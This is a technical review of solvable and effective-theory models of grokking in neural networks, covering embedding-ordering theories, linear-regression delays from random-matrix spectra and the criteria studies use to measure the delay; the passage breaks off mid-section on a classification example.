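# Solvable and effective-theory models of grokking

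## Delayed generalization and how a solvable model represents it

Grokking is generalization that appears long after a neural network has fitted its training data. The network first answers nearly all of its training examples correctly while doing no better than chance on new ones. After much more training that seems to change nothing, it starts to get the new ones right. Practitioners often stop training once performance on unseen data stops improving, so they would normally never see this later improvement.

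Experiments can measure the delay before generalization, but deriving its length and the conditions under which generalization never occurs requires a solvable model, a training problem simple enough to analyze mathematically. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare solvable models to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which physicists study to find mechanisms they then look for in more complex systems. In *Position*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) go further, saying that researchers should exhaust networks built from linear layers before turning to the nonlinear parts.

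### The original observation

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the effect in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in tables of arithmetic such as division modulo 97, where the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then wrap round. The network received each number as an abstract symbol, so it could learn about a number only from the equations that contained it. With half the table used for training, accuracy on that half came close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely moved before 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. On a table of permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30% of the entries available for training, removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. With larger shares, accuracy on the training entries and accuracy on the rest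 rose more nearly together. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, more than halved the data the network needed compared with most other interventions, though the million-step run did not use it. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) traces the behaviour to slightly earlier work, from 2020, on matrix sensing and simplified shallow networks.

### Losses, teachers and students

A loss is a number for how wrong a model's outputs are, for instance the average squared difference between output and label. Accuracy is the share of examples the model gets right. Both come in a training version, computed on the examples the model learns from, and a test version, computed on examples it has not seen. Training lowers only the training loss. Gradient descent does so in steps, moving the weights w against the slope of the loss L by an amount that the learning rate η sets. Theorists usually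 let the steps shrink to nothing, which gives gradient flow:

dw/dt = −∇L(w)

Gradient flow is a differential equation, and for some models it has a one-line solution. Weight decay adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss. Along any direction in which the data loss has zero gradient, the equation reduces to dw/dt = −λw, so the weights in that direction decay as e^(−λt).

The test loss is harder to handle because a theory needs a formula for it, whereas experiments estimate it from a held-out sample. The teacher-student setup provides a formula. A known function, the teacher, produces the labels, and a second model, the student, learns from them. Suppose both are linear, with weights w* and w, and each input consists of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The expected squared error on a new input is then exactly ‖w − w*‖², the squared distance between their weights. The training loss is (w − w*)ᵀΣ(w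 − w*), where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs. Both losses depend on the same vector, w − w*, so any difference between them must come from Σ.

### Lazy and rich training

Most networks are not linear in their weights, but some behave for a while as if they were. If the weights stay close to their starting point w₀, a first-order expansion describes the output well:

f(w) ≈ f(w₀) + ∇f·(w − w₀)

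Here the gradients ∇f at w₀ are fixed features, and training changes only their coefficients. Researchers call this lazy training. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), K(x, x′) = ∇f(w₀, x)·∇f(w₀, x′), measures the similarity between two inputs as the dot product of their gradients. For a squared loss, K determines the whole course of training, and the final predictor is the one that classical kernel regression would give.

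*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) says that networks can enter this regime through very wide layers, large initial weights, scaled-down labels, or an output multiplied by a large factor α. When α is large, a tiny movement of the weights changes the output enough to fit the data, so the weights hardly leave w₀. Simon and colleagues illustrate the effect of α with a two-layer student of 200 neurons learning from a three-neuron teacher. At α = 30 the loss fell while the student's weights stayed almost where they began, whereas at α = 0.1 the weights grew and clustered around the teacher's three directions.

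That second behaviour is rich training, in which the features themselves change, and it can also follow a different time course. A single weight in a linear model, starting from zero, approaches its target fastest at first and then levels off. If the model stores the same coefficient as a product of two small weights, each weight changes at a speed proportional to the size of the other, and Nam and colleagues show that the product stays near zero before rising in an S-shaped curve. A linearised network does not reproduce this curve or the reduction in data needed that comes from learning features. It may fit its training set well and still predict poorly on new inputs.

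### What a mathematical result can guarantee

Theories of grokking differ in how strong their claims are. An exact solution gives the error at every moment for a fully specified training problem. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) derives one for a linear student trained by gradient flow without weight decay, where the starting weights and Σ determine both losses for any dataset. The solution involves no approximation, but it doesn't justify conclusions about other models. An exact formula may also not be very informative by itself. To get a grokking time from theirs, Levi and colleagues replace the particular dataset with the typical behaviour of a very large one, treat the starting error as equally spread over all directions, and keep only the terms that matter late in training.

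The large-dataset step makes the result asymptotic, meaning that it holds in a limit, usually with the number of examples n and the input dimension d both growing while their ratio γ = d/n stays fixed. An asymptotic result can describe the typical case extremely precisely, including constants, but simulations are needed to find how large n must be for the formula to be accurate. Levi and colleagues found close agreement with simulations at d = 1,000 with no fitted parameters. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, derive plateau lengths in the limit of large samples and find that they already hold at n = 400. Asymptotic results also vary in rigor. Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2025), in *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, use dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT), which replaces the coupled motion of very many weights with a few self-consistent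 random processes. They justify those equations rigorously, but they obtain the times at which the network changes regime by guessing the form of the solution and checking that it is consistent.

Xu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the delay that holds at finite size. They show that in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay, fitting happens before one stated time and generalization after another, with probability at least 1 − δ. The delay is therefore at least the difference between the two times, but the bound is less precise because the delay could be longer. The theorem requires a teacher that the student can represent exactly, bounded features, enough examples, sufficiently more features than examples, and a small enough weight decay λ. Xu and colleagues object that the analysis by Levi and colleagues has no such formal guarantee. That's fair, although the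 analysis does match the simulations.

An effective theory describes a few chosen quantities with a simple law. It offers no guarantees in advance, so it is judged by its predictions. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) build such a theory for embeddings, the trainable vectors through which a network represents symbols. In their theory, the embeddings follow gradient descent on a simplified loss that leaves out the rest of the network. Where the predicted timing differs from real training runs, they suspect this omission is the cause. Simon and colleagues would generally accept the lack of guarantees in exchange for accurate predictions, because they want a theory of deep learning to predict average behaviour and consider worst-case bounds less important.

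### From two decay rates to a delay

Take an invented pair of error curves, both starting at 1. The training error is e^(−0.1t) and the test error is e^(−0.001t), with t counted in steps. An error that decays at rate r falls to a threshold c at time ln(1/c)/r, so the delay between the two crossings is

ln(1/c) × (1/0.001 − 1/0.1) = 990 × ln(1/c)

With a threshold of c = 0.5, the training error crosses at step 7 and the test error at step 693, a delay of 686 steps. With c = 0.1, they cross at steps 23 and 2,303, a delay of 2,280 steps, and with c = 0.01 the delay doubles to about 4,560. The error curves are the same in each case, and neither changes abruptly at the crossing, though an accuracy based on such a threshold can rise sharply there. The ratio of the two crossing times is 100 for every c.

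A gap can also arise when the two errors decay at the same rate. If the test error also decayed at rate 0.1 but started at 100, it would trail the training error by 46 steps at every threshold below 1. If the test error levelled off at 0.05, we would measure a delay using a threshold of 0.1, but a failure to generalize using 0.01. A grokking time is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the criterion used to measure it.

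### Criteria in use

Published studies differ in where they place the two marks that bound the delay. Many read them off accuracy curves. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) does this for networks of different sizes and keeps the shortest delay among ten random seeds for each size. *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* (Miller, Gleeson and colleagues, 2024) first fits a smooth S-shaped curve to each accuracy record so that noise does not shift the mark.

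| Study | Training data fitted | Generalization reached |
|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | 99% training accuracy | 99% validation accuracy |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 99% training accuracy | 98% validation accuracy |
| Levi and colleagues | 95% training accuracy | 95% test accuracy |
| Gning and Dohmatob | a chosen training accuracy | a chosen test accuracy, 95% in the experiments |
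| Xu and colleagues | last step with training loss at or above ε | first step with test loss at or below c (ε = c = 0.01 in the experiments) |
| Liu and colleagues, hyperparameter maps | 90% training accuracy | 90% validation accuracy |
| Liu and colleagues, embedding theory | no separate mark | embedding index above 0.95 |
| Miller and colleagues | midpoint of the training accuracy curve | midpoint of the test accuracy curve |

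Regression outputs are rarely exactly right, so Levi and colleagues count an output as correct when its squared error is below a chosen ε. The errors in their model follow a bell curve whose variance is the loss, so about 95% of them lie within two standard deviations of zero. Accuracy therefore reaches 95% when the loss has fallen to ε/4, which turns an accuracy criterion into a loss criterion. Gning and Dohmatob set the time to infinity when a run never reaches its target, so that delay and failure are measured on the same scale. Miller and colleagues divide the gap by the training time, which gives 99 in the invented example at any threshold, as long as both curves use the same one.

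Liu and colleagues' embedding index is computed from the embeddings alone, without using the model's answers. When the task is addition, well-ordered embeddings should satisfy E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n whenever i + j = m + n, so that the four vectors form a parallelogram. The index is the share of these parallelograms that the embeddings form, within a small tolerance. It equals 1 for embeddings evenly spaced along a line and is almost always 0 for random ones.

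Kumar and colleagues prefer to identify grokking from the loss rather than from accuracy. In one of their modular arithmetic runs, the two measures largely agreed. Training accuracy became perfect when the training loss was about 0.06, and test accuracy rose just as the test loss fell below that level. In a teacher-student regression task, the training and test losses fell together throughout, but the same run looked like grokking at some of the error thresholds used to define accuracy and not at others. Their advice seems right for regression, where the investigator chooses the threshold. A late rise in accuracy is harder to dismiss in classification, where the task itself defines a correct answer.

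### Five accounts of the delay

Liu and colleagues attribute late generalization to embeddings that are slow to settle into the ordered arrangement the task requires. Levi and colleagues attribute it to the uneven geometry of a finite sample. The student corrects its errors slowly along directions in which the training inputs hardly vary, but errors in those directions contribute fully to the test loss. In the ridge regression of Xu and colleagues, the data do not affect part of the initial weights, and weight decay takes a time of order 1/λ to shrink that part toward zero. Kumar and colleagues argue that the network first fits the data lazily, with features poorly suited to the target, and learns better ones only later. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, describe a phase transition in networks at statistical equilibrium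 rather than over training time. Past a critical point, some neurons abruptly align with the teacher, as droplets form in a vapour.

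## Delay as the time embeddings take to become ordered

A network that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 can answer 5 + 9 only if its internal representation of 5 + 9 resembles that of 6 + 8. Randomly initialized embeddings lack this resemblance, so training has to create it. Liu and colleagues attribute the delay to the time this takes. For a simplified network that learns ordinary addition, they derive this time from the training set alone.

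### Parallelograms

The model handles the symbols 0 to p − 1. It looks up a trainable vector E_i for each symbol, adds the two vectors and passes the sum to a decoder, a small neural network that produces the answer:

(i, j) → Dec(E_i + E_j)

Every answer c has a target Y_c, which is a fixed random vector in the regression version and a class label in the classification version. The targets are arbitrary, so the decoder cannot infer the target for 14 from those for 13 and 15. Since i + j and j + i count as one example, there are p(p + 1)/2 examples, or 55 when p = 10. Building the addition step into the network is less restrictive than it looks, because the same form can represent any commutative operation. Multiplication, for instance, becomes addition after taking logarithms.

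Four symbols form a parallelogram when E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n. Suppose that the training set contains (i, j) and (m, n) with i + j = m + n, that the training loss is zero, and that the decoder is injective, meaning that it never gives the same output for two different inputs. Zero loss implies

Dec(E_i + E_j) = Y_{i+j} = Y_{m+n} = Dec(E_m + E_n)

and injectivity then gives E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n. Two training pairs with the same sum therefore force a parallelogram. Two training pairs with different sums cannot form one, because the decoder would have to give two outputs for a single input.

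Liu and colleagues measure this ordering with the embedding index described earlier, which they call the representation quality index (RQI). If P₀ is the set of all parallelograms that correct addition allows and P(R) is the subset that the embeddings R form, then

RQI = |P(R)| / |P₀|

To connect the index with accuracy, they counted an unseen pair as answerable if it formed a parallelogram with a training pair. For one-dimensional embeddings and p = 10, this count agreed well with the accuracy of trained networks. For the six permutations of three objects, it gave only a lower bound on accuracy, so those networks must also have generalized in some other way.

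### An example with four symbols

With the symbols 0 to 3, correct addition allows three parallelograms:

E₀ + E₂ = 2E₁, E₀ + E₃ = E₁ + E₂, E₁ + E₃ = 2E₂

Training on (0,2), (1,1), (1,3) and (2,2) forces the first and last equations to hold. Rearranged, they give E₁ − E₀ = E₂ − E₁ = E₃ − E₂, so the embeddings are equally spaced. The middle equation follows, although neither of its pairs was in the training set. If we then teach the network the answer to 0 + 3, it can also answer 1 + 2.

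Training on (0,3) and (1,2) alone forces only the middle equation to hold. Placing the four symbols at positions 0, 1, 5 and 6 satisfies it, since 0 + 6 = 1 + 5, but gives an RQI of only 1/3. The positions for the pair (0,2) sum to 5, while those for (1,1) sum to 2. Adding (0,2) to the training set would therefore teach the decoder what to output at 5, but would not help it with (1,1).

Even perfect spacing does not guarantee perfect accuracy. In this example, the sums 0, 1, 5 and 6 each come from only one pair, so if that pair is missing from the training set, the model cannot get its answer from another pair with the same sum. When p = 10, four of the 55 pairs have a sum that no other pair shares.

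### An effective loss for the embeddings

The argument so far describes the end of training and leaves out how long it takes to get there. To find the time, Liu and colleagues replace the network's loss with a simpler one, which they motivate with a linear decoder, Dec(r) = Ar + b. Let r and r′ be the embedding sums of two training pairs that share the target y. Gradient flow with learning rate η moves r at velocity −ηAᵀ(Ar + b − y), and r′ likewise. Subtracting one from the other gives

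d(r − r′)/dt = −η AᵀA (r − r′)

The target has cancelled, and the two sums attract each other as if a spring joined them. If the decoder learns so slowly that A keeps its initial value, for which standard initialization gives AᵀA ≈ I, the energy of the spring is ½|r − r′|². The effective loss averages the squared gap over P₀(D), the parallelograms that the training set D implies directly, and divides by the overall size of the embeddings:

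ℓ_eff = ℓ₀/Z₀, where ℓ₀ = mean of |E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|² over P₀(D) and Z₀ = Σ|E_k|²

Without the division, the embeddings could minimize the loss by shrinking to zero. With it, multiplying every embedding by the same constant leaves ℓ_eff unchanged, so the gradient has no component along R and Z₀ stays constant. The second conserved quantity is the sum of the embeddings, ΣE_k. Each gap contains two embeddings with a plus sign and two with a minus sign, so the forces from ℓ₀ add up to zero. This sum is conserved only if the embeddings have mean zero, as the normalized embeddings in the theory do.

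### The grokking time

Because ℓ₀ is quadratic, its gradient is linear in the embeddings. Each embedding dimension obeys the same equations, so it is enough to take one and stack its p coordinates into a vector R. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ₀, divided by Z₀, the flow is

dR/dt = −HR

Liu and colleagues drop a term proportional to R from the full gradient. That term scales all the embeddings by a common factor and keeps Z₀ fixed. It does not change their relative positions, so dropping it does not affect how long they take to become ordered.

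Let μ₁ ≤ μ₂ ≤ μ₃ ≤ … be the eigenvalues of H. The part of R along the k-th eigenvector decays as e^(−μ_k t). The first two eigenvalues are always zero, because shifting or stretching an evenly spaced line leaves every parallelogram intact. Everything else is disorder, and the slowest part of it decays at the rate μ₃. The number of steps in which it shrinks by a factor of e is

n = 1/(ημ₃)

If the training set leaves the embeddings free to change in ways other than shifting and stretching, the eigenvalue μ₃ is zero and they never become ordered. μ₃ therefore determines both whether the embeddings become ordered and how long they take.

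In the four-symbol example, the time depends on which pairs are in the training set. With the embeddings scaled to unit variance, Z₀ = 4, and training on (0,2), (1,1), (1,3) and (2,2) gives nonzero eigenvalues of 0.5 and 2.5. At a learning rate of 0.001, the slowest-decaying disorder shrinks by a factor of e every 2,000 steps. Adding (0,3) and (1,2) to the training set raises μ₃ from 0.5 to 1 and halves the time. With (0,3) and (1,2) alone, three eigenvalues are zero and the time is infinite.

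### Prediction and measurement

For p = 10, Liu and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen training set determines the line. The probability rises sharply when the set contains about 40% of the 55 pairs, or 22 examples. They then trained networks and recorded how many steps it took for the RQI to exceed 0.95, and the transition appeared at about the same fraction.

The 40% figure applies to randomly drawn pairs, and a careful choice needs far fewer. The ten pairs that sum to 8 or 9 are enough to make every gap between neighbouring symbols the same. A decoder trained on only those ten would still learn just two answers, so the threshold for order need not be the threshold for accuracy. The threshold for order comes from counting equations, whereas the thresholds in regression models depend on the ratio of dimensions to samples.

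The fraction depends on the operation too. For permutations of three objects, where the order of the operands matters, Liu and colleagues represented each permutation by a trainable matrix and multiplied the matrices instead of adding vectors. Deducing a new parallelogram then takes three known ones rather than the two needed for addition, and the measured transition moved to about 50%.

Above the threshold, μ₃ grows on average with the size of the training set, so the theory correctly predicts that trained networks need fewer steps when the training set is larger. In one comparison of trajectories, both the theoretical and the real embeddings took about 3n steps to reach the line, which is reasonable because only about 5% of the slowest-decaying disorder remains by then. But the predicted and measured step counts agree only qualitatively.

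Trained networks also formed fewer parallelograms than their training data implied. In runs with four symbols, a decoder that learned ten times faster than the embeddings left them more disordered than one that learned ten times slower. The effective loss does not include the decoder, so it cannot reproduce this difference.

### The memorization time that the theory lacks

The omission matters more for the delay than for the ordering time. A network with zero training loss and an injective decoder already has ordered embeddings wherever the training data require it, so under those assumptions there is no delay. Networks that grok fit their training data while the embeddings are still disordered. This is possible because the decoder is not injective and learns to send scattered points to the same answer. The formula 1/(ημ₃) estimates the time from the start of training until the embeddings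 are ordered. To get the delay, we would have to subtract the time the network takes to memorize the training data, and the theory has no expression for that.

Liu and colleagues mapped the delay by experiment instead. They trained on 45 of the 55 pairs, varied the learning rates and the decoder's weight decay, and sorted the runs into four phases by when accuracy reached 90%, with a limit of 100,000 steps.

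| Phase | Training accuracy reaches 90% | Validation accuracy reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes, less than 1,000 steps later |
| Grokking | yes | yes, but later than that |
| Memorization | yes | no |
| Confusion | no | no |

Grokking occurred at training settings between those that led to comprehension and those that led to memorization. Models whose decoder learned quickly while their embeddings learned slowly memorized the training data. Models with an extremely slow decoder eventually generalized, but took a long time because the decoder itself had to learn. In a transformer trained on addition modulo 53, heavy dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, led to generalization in under 1,000 steps and removed the delay. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that grokking results from badly chosen training settings.

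Later measurements support the idea of a race between embeddings and decoder. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) tracked the final layer separately from the rest of the network on modular addition, permutations and a parity task. Before generalization, updates to the final layer favored the training examples. In one case examined in detail, they did so most strongly at about the time training accuracy peaked. The representation beneath the final layer was also improving during this period, but more slowly.

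### Theories in which the decoder learns too

Baek, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *GenEFT*, put the decoder back for a single pair of embeddings that should end up in the same place. In one dimension, let r be half the distance between them and a the decoder's gain, the amount by which its output changes per unit of distance. With separate learning rates for the embeddings and the decoder, gradient flow gives

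dr/dt = −η_emb a² r, da/dt = −2η_dec r² a

The two embeddings attract each other, but the attraction weakens as the gain falls. Either r or a reaches zero first. If r does, the embeddings merge, which Baek and colleagues identify with generalization. If a does, the decoder has gone flat between two points that are still apart, and the network has memorized the pair. The quantity

a²/(2η_dec) − r²/η_emb

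never changes during training, so its initial value decides the outcome. A positive value leads to merging and a negative one to memorization.

These equations also suggest why grokking occurs near the boundary with memorization. When the embeddings merge, they approach each other at a final rate of η_emb a₀² − 2η_dec r₀², where a₀ and r₀ are the initial values, and this rate falls to zero at the boundary. On the boundary, the error due to the pair's separation, which is proportional to a²r², eventually falls as 1/t², while r² falls only as 1/t. When the gain and distance terms in the conserved quantity are equal, reducing r² a hundredfold takes eleven times as long as reducing the error by the same factor. The model itself therefore produces a delay between the network fitting the pair and the pair's embeddings meeting.

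Baek and colleagues' experiments show that both learning rates matter but do not settle whether the formula is right. They trained networks on relations among 30 numbers, such as equality modulo 3, and report that the boundary between generalization and memorization matched their formula. The formula depends only on the ratio of the two rates, which implies a boundary of slope 1 on logarithmic axes. They describe the measured slope as 1 in one place and as −1 in another, and their rule of thumb, that the product of the two rates should stay below about 10⁻⁷, fits a slope of −1.

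van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, reach a similar condition without assuming a lookup table of embeddings. They treat the map from input to representation and the map from representation to output as arbitrary smooth functions, and approximate both by straight lines between two nearby data points. If Δx and Δy are the distances between the two inputs and between their targets, the final distance h between their representations satisfies

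h² = ½A + √(¼A² + B²), with B² = (η_enc/η_dec) Δx² Δy²

Here η_enc and η_dec are effective learning rates for the two maps, which van Rossem and Saxe fit to each network. The other term, A = h₀² − (η_enc/η_dec) g₀² Δx², depends on the initial distance h₀ and the initial decoder gain g₀. Two inputs with the same target merge when small initial weights make A negligible, but large initial weights can let them keep some distance from their random initialization. In both cases, whether the points merge depends on the sign of A, which reflects the relative size of gain and distance, much as the conserved quantity in *GenEFT* does.

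A 20-layer network trained on exclusive-or, a task with four examples, merged its representations as predicted, but a two-layer network merged only one of the two pairs. On a data set of handwritten digits, the correlation between predicted and measured distances was 0.70. Van Rossem and Saxe see no clear way to extend the theory to larger data sets. The theory also covers only two training points, so it has no test error from which to derive a delay. Their later paper, *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), applies the idea of merging to a different kind of generalization. It studies recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, on the task of tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. With enough training, the networks abruptly began to generalize to sequences of any length. According to the paper's effective theory, this happens because representations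 merge until they form the states of a simple machine that solves the task.

Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, takes the opposite limit from Liu and colleagues. Instead of a decoder that hardly moves, he assumes one that is always optimal for the current embeddings. A two-layer network with more hidden units than training examples can almost always fit the training set exactly, whatever its embeddings. When weight decay λ is very small, the embeddings E then move so as to reduce

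λ(‖E‖² + ‖W(E)‖²)

where W(E) is the smallest decoder that fits the training data exactly. Musat derived a closed-form expression for the resulting motion and simulated it for addition modulo 37, with 70% of the pairs for training. The training loss was zero from the first step to the last. Test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and became perfect after about 2,000, so the whole wait came after memorization. The expression gives the velocity of the embeddings, however, and Musat had to run the simulation to find the waiting time.

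The two limits also differ in what moves the embeddings. In the derivation by Liu and colleagues, the attraction comes from prediction errors. It disappears from the real gradient once the network fits both pairs exactly, but remains in the effective loss. In Musat's version, the errors are already zero, and weight decay drives the ordering because more ordered embeddings allow smaller decoder weights. Musat's version seems to better describe a network that has fully memorized its data under a squared loss, the only loss Musat treats. It cannot cover every case, since the million-step run of Power and colleagues used no weight decay.

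### Distance and shape

The RQI uses Euclidean distance, which may not be the distance relevant to the decoder. If embeddings were perfectly ordered in one dimension and random in all the others, the RQI would be close to zero, but a decoder that used only the ordered dimension could still generalize. In modular addition, some decoders divide the plane into wedges and give the same answer for any two points in the same wedge, even if they are far apart.

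Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, had earlier modelled this second case. He trained a small network with two-dimensional embeddings on addition modulo 17 and found that the embeddings settled into grids or circles. Embedding sums with the same answer clustered together in the grids and lined up along rays from the origin in the circles. Circles became more common under stronger weight decay. Muşat wrote down forces for clustering and alignment, including a repulsion between sums with different answers, and let 17 particles move under these forces alone. The particles formed the same grids and circles. Doubling the aligning force from its standard value raised the number of circles from 17 to 56 in 100 simulations. Muşat justified the forces with a qualitative argument about the decoder, and the simulation explains the final shapes without a separate memorization stage.

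In *Neural Embeddings Evolve as Interacting Particles*, Mehta, Liu and Tegmark inferred the forces by fitting a second neural network to the motion of embeddings as networks learn addition. The attraction they found is locally quadratic, as the effective loss assumes. They also found a repulsion, which the effective loss replaces only crudely, by dividing by Z₀. For modular addition, *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) uses exactly solvable linear differential equations to describe how several circular patterns in the embeddings compete.

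### Changing the embeddings directly

If slow embeddings cause the delay, changing how they learn should change the delay. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) reports that holding the embedding layer fixed suppressed grokking and left the embeddings without visible structure. In *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, AlquBoj and AlQuabeh (2025) found that simple networks without an embedding layer could generalize on modular arithmetic immediately, and that adding one introduced the delay. They attribute the slowness partly to symbols that are rare in the training data, whose embeddings receive few updates, and partly to the way embeddings and later weights multiply each other, which makes progress depend on the initial values. Giving the embeddings their own learning rate sped up training. The effective loss of Liu and colleagues includes neither cause.

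*How to Tame Grokking* (2026) intervenes on the representation as a whole. In ordinary training on modular addition, the effective dimension of the network's representations stayed high for most of the run and collapsed near the onset of generalization. When the experimenters induced the collapse early, the effective dimension had halved by about step 2,300, but the network did not grok until about step 6,800. In ordinary training, the collapse was strongest in the deepest hidden layer, so the ordering that matters may not be confined to the embeddings.

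## Delay in linear models trained without weight decay

Training a linear model only adjusts the weights on fixed inputs, so the model has no embeddings to organize. It can still generalize long after fitting its training data, even without weight decay. For linear regression, Levi and colleagues derived the length of this delay from the learning rate and the ratio of input dimensions to training examples.

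### One error vector, two losses

With a linear teacher and standard Gaussian inputs, both losses depend on D = w − w*, the difference between the student's weights and the teacher's. The training loss DᵀΣD, where Σ is again the covariance of the training inputs, has the gradient 2ΣD. Gradient flow with learning rate η therefore gives

dD/dt = −2ηΣD, so D(t) = exp(−2ηΣt) D₀

Each eigenvector of Σ is a direction in input space, and its eigenvalue ν is the variance of the training inputs along it. In that direction the student's error shrinks as e^(−2ηνt), and the square of the error as e^(−4ηνt). The two losses are

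training loss = D₀ᵀ exp(−4ηΣt) Σ D₀

test loss = D₀ᵀ exp(−4ηΣt) D₀

The training and test losses differ only by the factor of Σ in the training loss. Where ν is small, the student corrects its error slowly. Because of Σ, this error adds little to the training loss, but it counts fully in the test loss.

Suppose there are two directions, with variances 1 and 0.01, and the student starts with an error of 1 in each. At η = 0.01, 200 steps lower the training loss from 1.01 to just under 0.01, but they lower the test loss only from 2 to 0.92. The test loss takes about 11,600 steps to fall to the level the training loss reached in 200.

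### The spectrum of a random sample

The Gaussian distribution has variance 1 in every direction, so any unevenness in Σ comes from having a finite number of examples. When n and d are both large and γ = d/n is fixed, the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about random matrices. For γ below 1, they lie between ν₋ = (1−√γ)² and ν₊ = (1+√γ)², with density

p(ν) = √((ν₊ − ν)(ν − ν₋)) / (2πγν)

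If the initial error has length 1, the training loss is the average of νe^(−4ηνt) over this distribution, and the test loss is the average of e^(−4ηνt).

Late in training, only the directions with eigenvalues near ν₋ still contribute. Apart from a power of t, both losses then decay at the rate 4η(1−√γ)², and the test loss is larger than the training loss by a factor of 1/(1−√γ)². The delay is the time the test loss needs to fall by that factor:

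delay ≈ ln[1/(1−√γ)] / [2η(1−√γ)²]

As in the invented case where two errors decayed at the same rate from different starting values, the test loss trails the training loss by the same number of steps at every threshold small enough for both crossings to happen late. Levi and colleagues used a threshold of ε = 0.001 in most of their experiments, and the losses cross it before they have fully separated. Solving the late-time expressions for the losses at that threshold gives shorter delays than the formula.

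| γ | Range of eigenvalues | Late ratio of test loss to training loss | Delay from the formula, η = 0.01 | Delay at ε = 0.001, η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 2.1 | 41 steps | about 23 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.086 to 2.91 | 12 | 716 steps | about 430 steps |
| 0.9 | 0.0026 to 3.80 | 380 | 56,000 steps | about 20,000 steps |

With plentiful data, γ is close to 0, Σ is close to the identity matrix, and the delay vanishes. As γ approaches 1, the delay grows as 2 ln[2/(1−γ)] / [η(1−γ)²], so halving 1−γ more than quadruples the delay.

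When γ > 1, the student never generalizes perfectly. The n training examples span at most n of the d directions, and the eigenvalue is zero in each of the others. The training loss has no gradient in those directions, so without the weight decay that Xu and colleagues use, the weights' components along them never change. These directions make up a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the total, and the test loss levels off at that fraction of its initial value. At γ = 1.5, a third of the initial test loss remains, and with ε = 0.001 the test accuracy never exceeds about 4%.

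### More outputs, larger weights and noisy labels

Levi and colleagues also studied models with several outputs. The effective learning rate is then η divided by the number of outputs, which lengthens the delay. But their initialization also makes the starting loss inversely proportional to the number of outputs, so with enough outputs, nearly every prediction is within ε of the correct one from the beginning and there is no delay. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the delay was longest with about 50 outputs.

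Multiplying the student's initial weights by s multiplies both losses by (1 + s²)/2, which has the same effect as dividing ε by that number. So when γ is below 1, larger initial weights lengthen the delay, but only up to the value given by the formula.

In an early version of their paper, Levi and colleagues wrote that noise in the training labels adds a constant to the test loss. In the published version, they wrote that it instead adds a constant to the training loss and doesn't change the student's training trajectory, so the test loss still goes to zero. That is true only if the noise's correlation with the inputs averages to zero, as it would with fresh noise at every step. A student trained on a fixed set of noisy labels fits some of the noise. Least squares then leaves a test loss of σ²γ/(1−γ), where σ² is the noise variance, which is 9σ² at γ = 0.9.

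The solution also describes some networks with a hidden layer. In a two-layer linear network, the product of the weight matrices follows the same equation, with an extra factor that depends on the size of the weights. Levi and colleagues treated this factor as constant, which gives the one-layer solution with a lower learning rate. This solution matched networks with 1,000 inputs, 50 or 200 hidden units and five outputs. A similar network with a nonlinear hidden layer also followed it closely. Levi and colleagues expect this agreement in wide networks, which come close to lazy training.

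### How far the delay is an artefact of accuracy

Counting an output as correct when its squared error is below ε makes the test accuracy a function of the test loss L alone:

accuracy = erf(√(ε/2L))

where erf is the error function. Levi and colleagues point out that L falls smoothly and that nothing special happens to the student when it drops below the threshold. They conclude that the late rise in accuracy is an artefact of how accuracy is defined, and that it marks no transition from memorization to understanding.

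The argument rules out a sudden change in the student, but the delay remains when we compare losses instead of accuracy.

 The late ratio of 380 at γ = 0.9 does not depend on any threshold.

The rise in accuracy is not very sudden either, because the loss has to fall by a factor of about 1,000 for accuracy to go from 5% to 95%. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, training accuracy reaches 95% after about 2,400 steps, when test accuracy is already about 17%. Test accuracy then takes another 20,000 steps to reach 95%. The model produces a long delay, but not the long period of chance-level test accuracy that Power and colleagues saw.

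Levi and colleagues acknowledge other differences in the published version, where they call their mechanism "clearly not a general theory of grokking". The test loss of a network that groks sometimes rises before it falls. This cannot happen in their model, because the test loss changes at −4η times the training loss, a rate that is never positive. The model also has no counterpart to the ordered weights found in networks that learn modular arithmetic. They do expect that accuracy can change quickly while the loss changes slowly beyond their model too, and their preliminary experiments on modular addition were consistent with this.

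### Classes with a gap between them

A classification task requires no choice of ε, because a label is either right or wrong. *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2022) analyzes two classification problems with a squared loss, so the weights still follow a linear equation. In both problems a gap separates the classes, and the test error can reach exactly zero at a finite time. The paper defines the grokking time as the time between the training error reaching zero and the test error reaching zero.

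The simpler problem takes place on a line. Positive examples lie to the right of a point g, with a density that falls off exponentially, and negative examples are their mirror image to the left of −g. The student learns only the position b of the boundary and labels everything to its right as positive. With equal numbers of examples in each class, gradient flow moves the boundary toward the mean x̄ of the training inputs:

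b(t) = x̄ + (b₀ − x̄)e^(−t)

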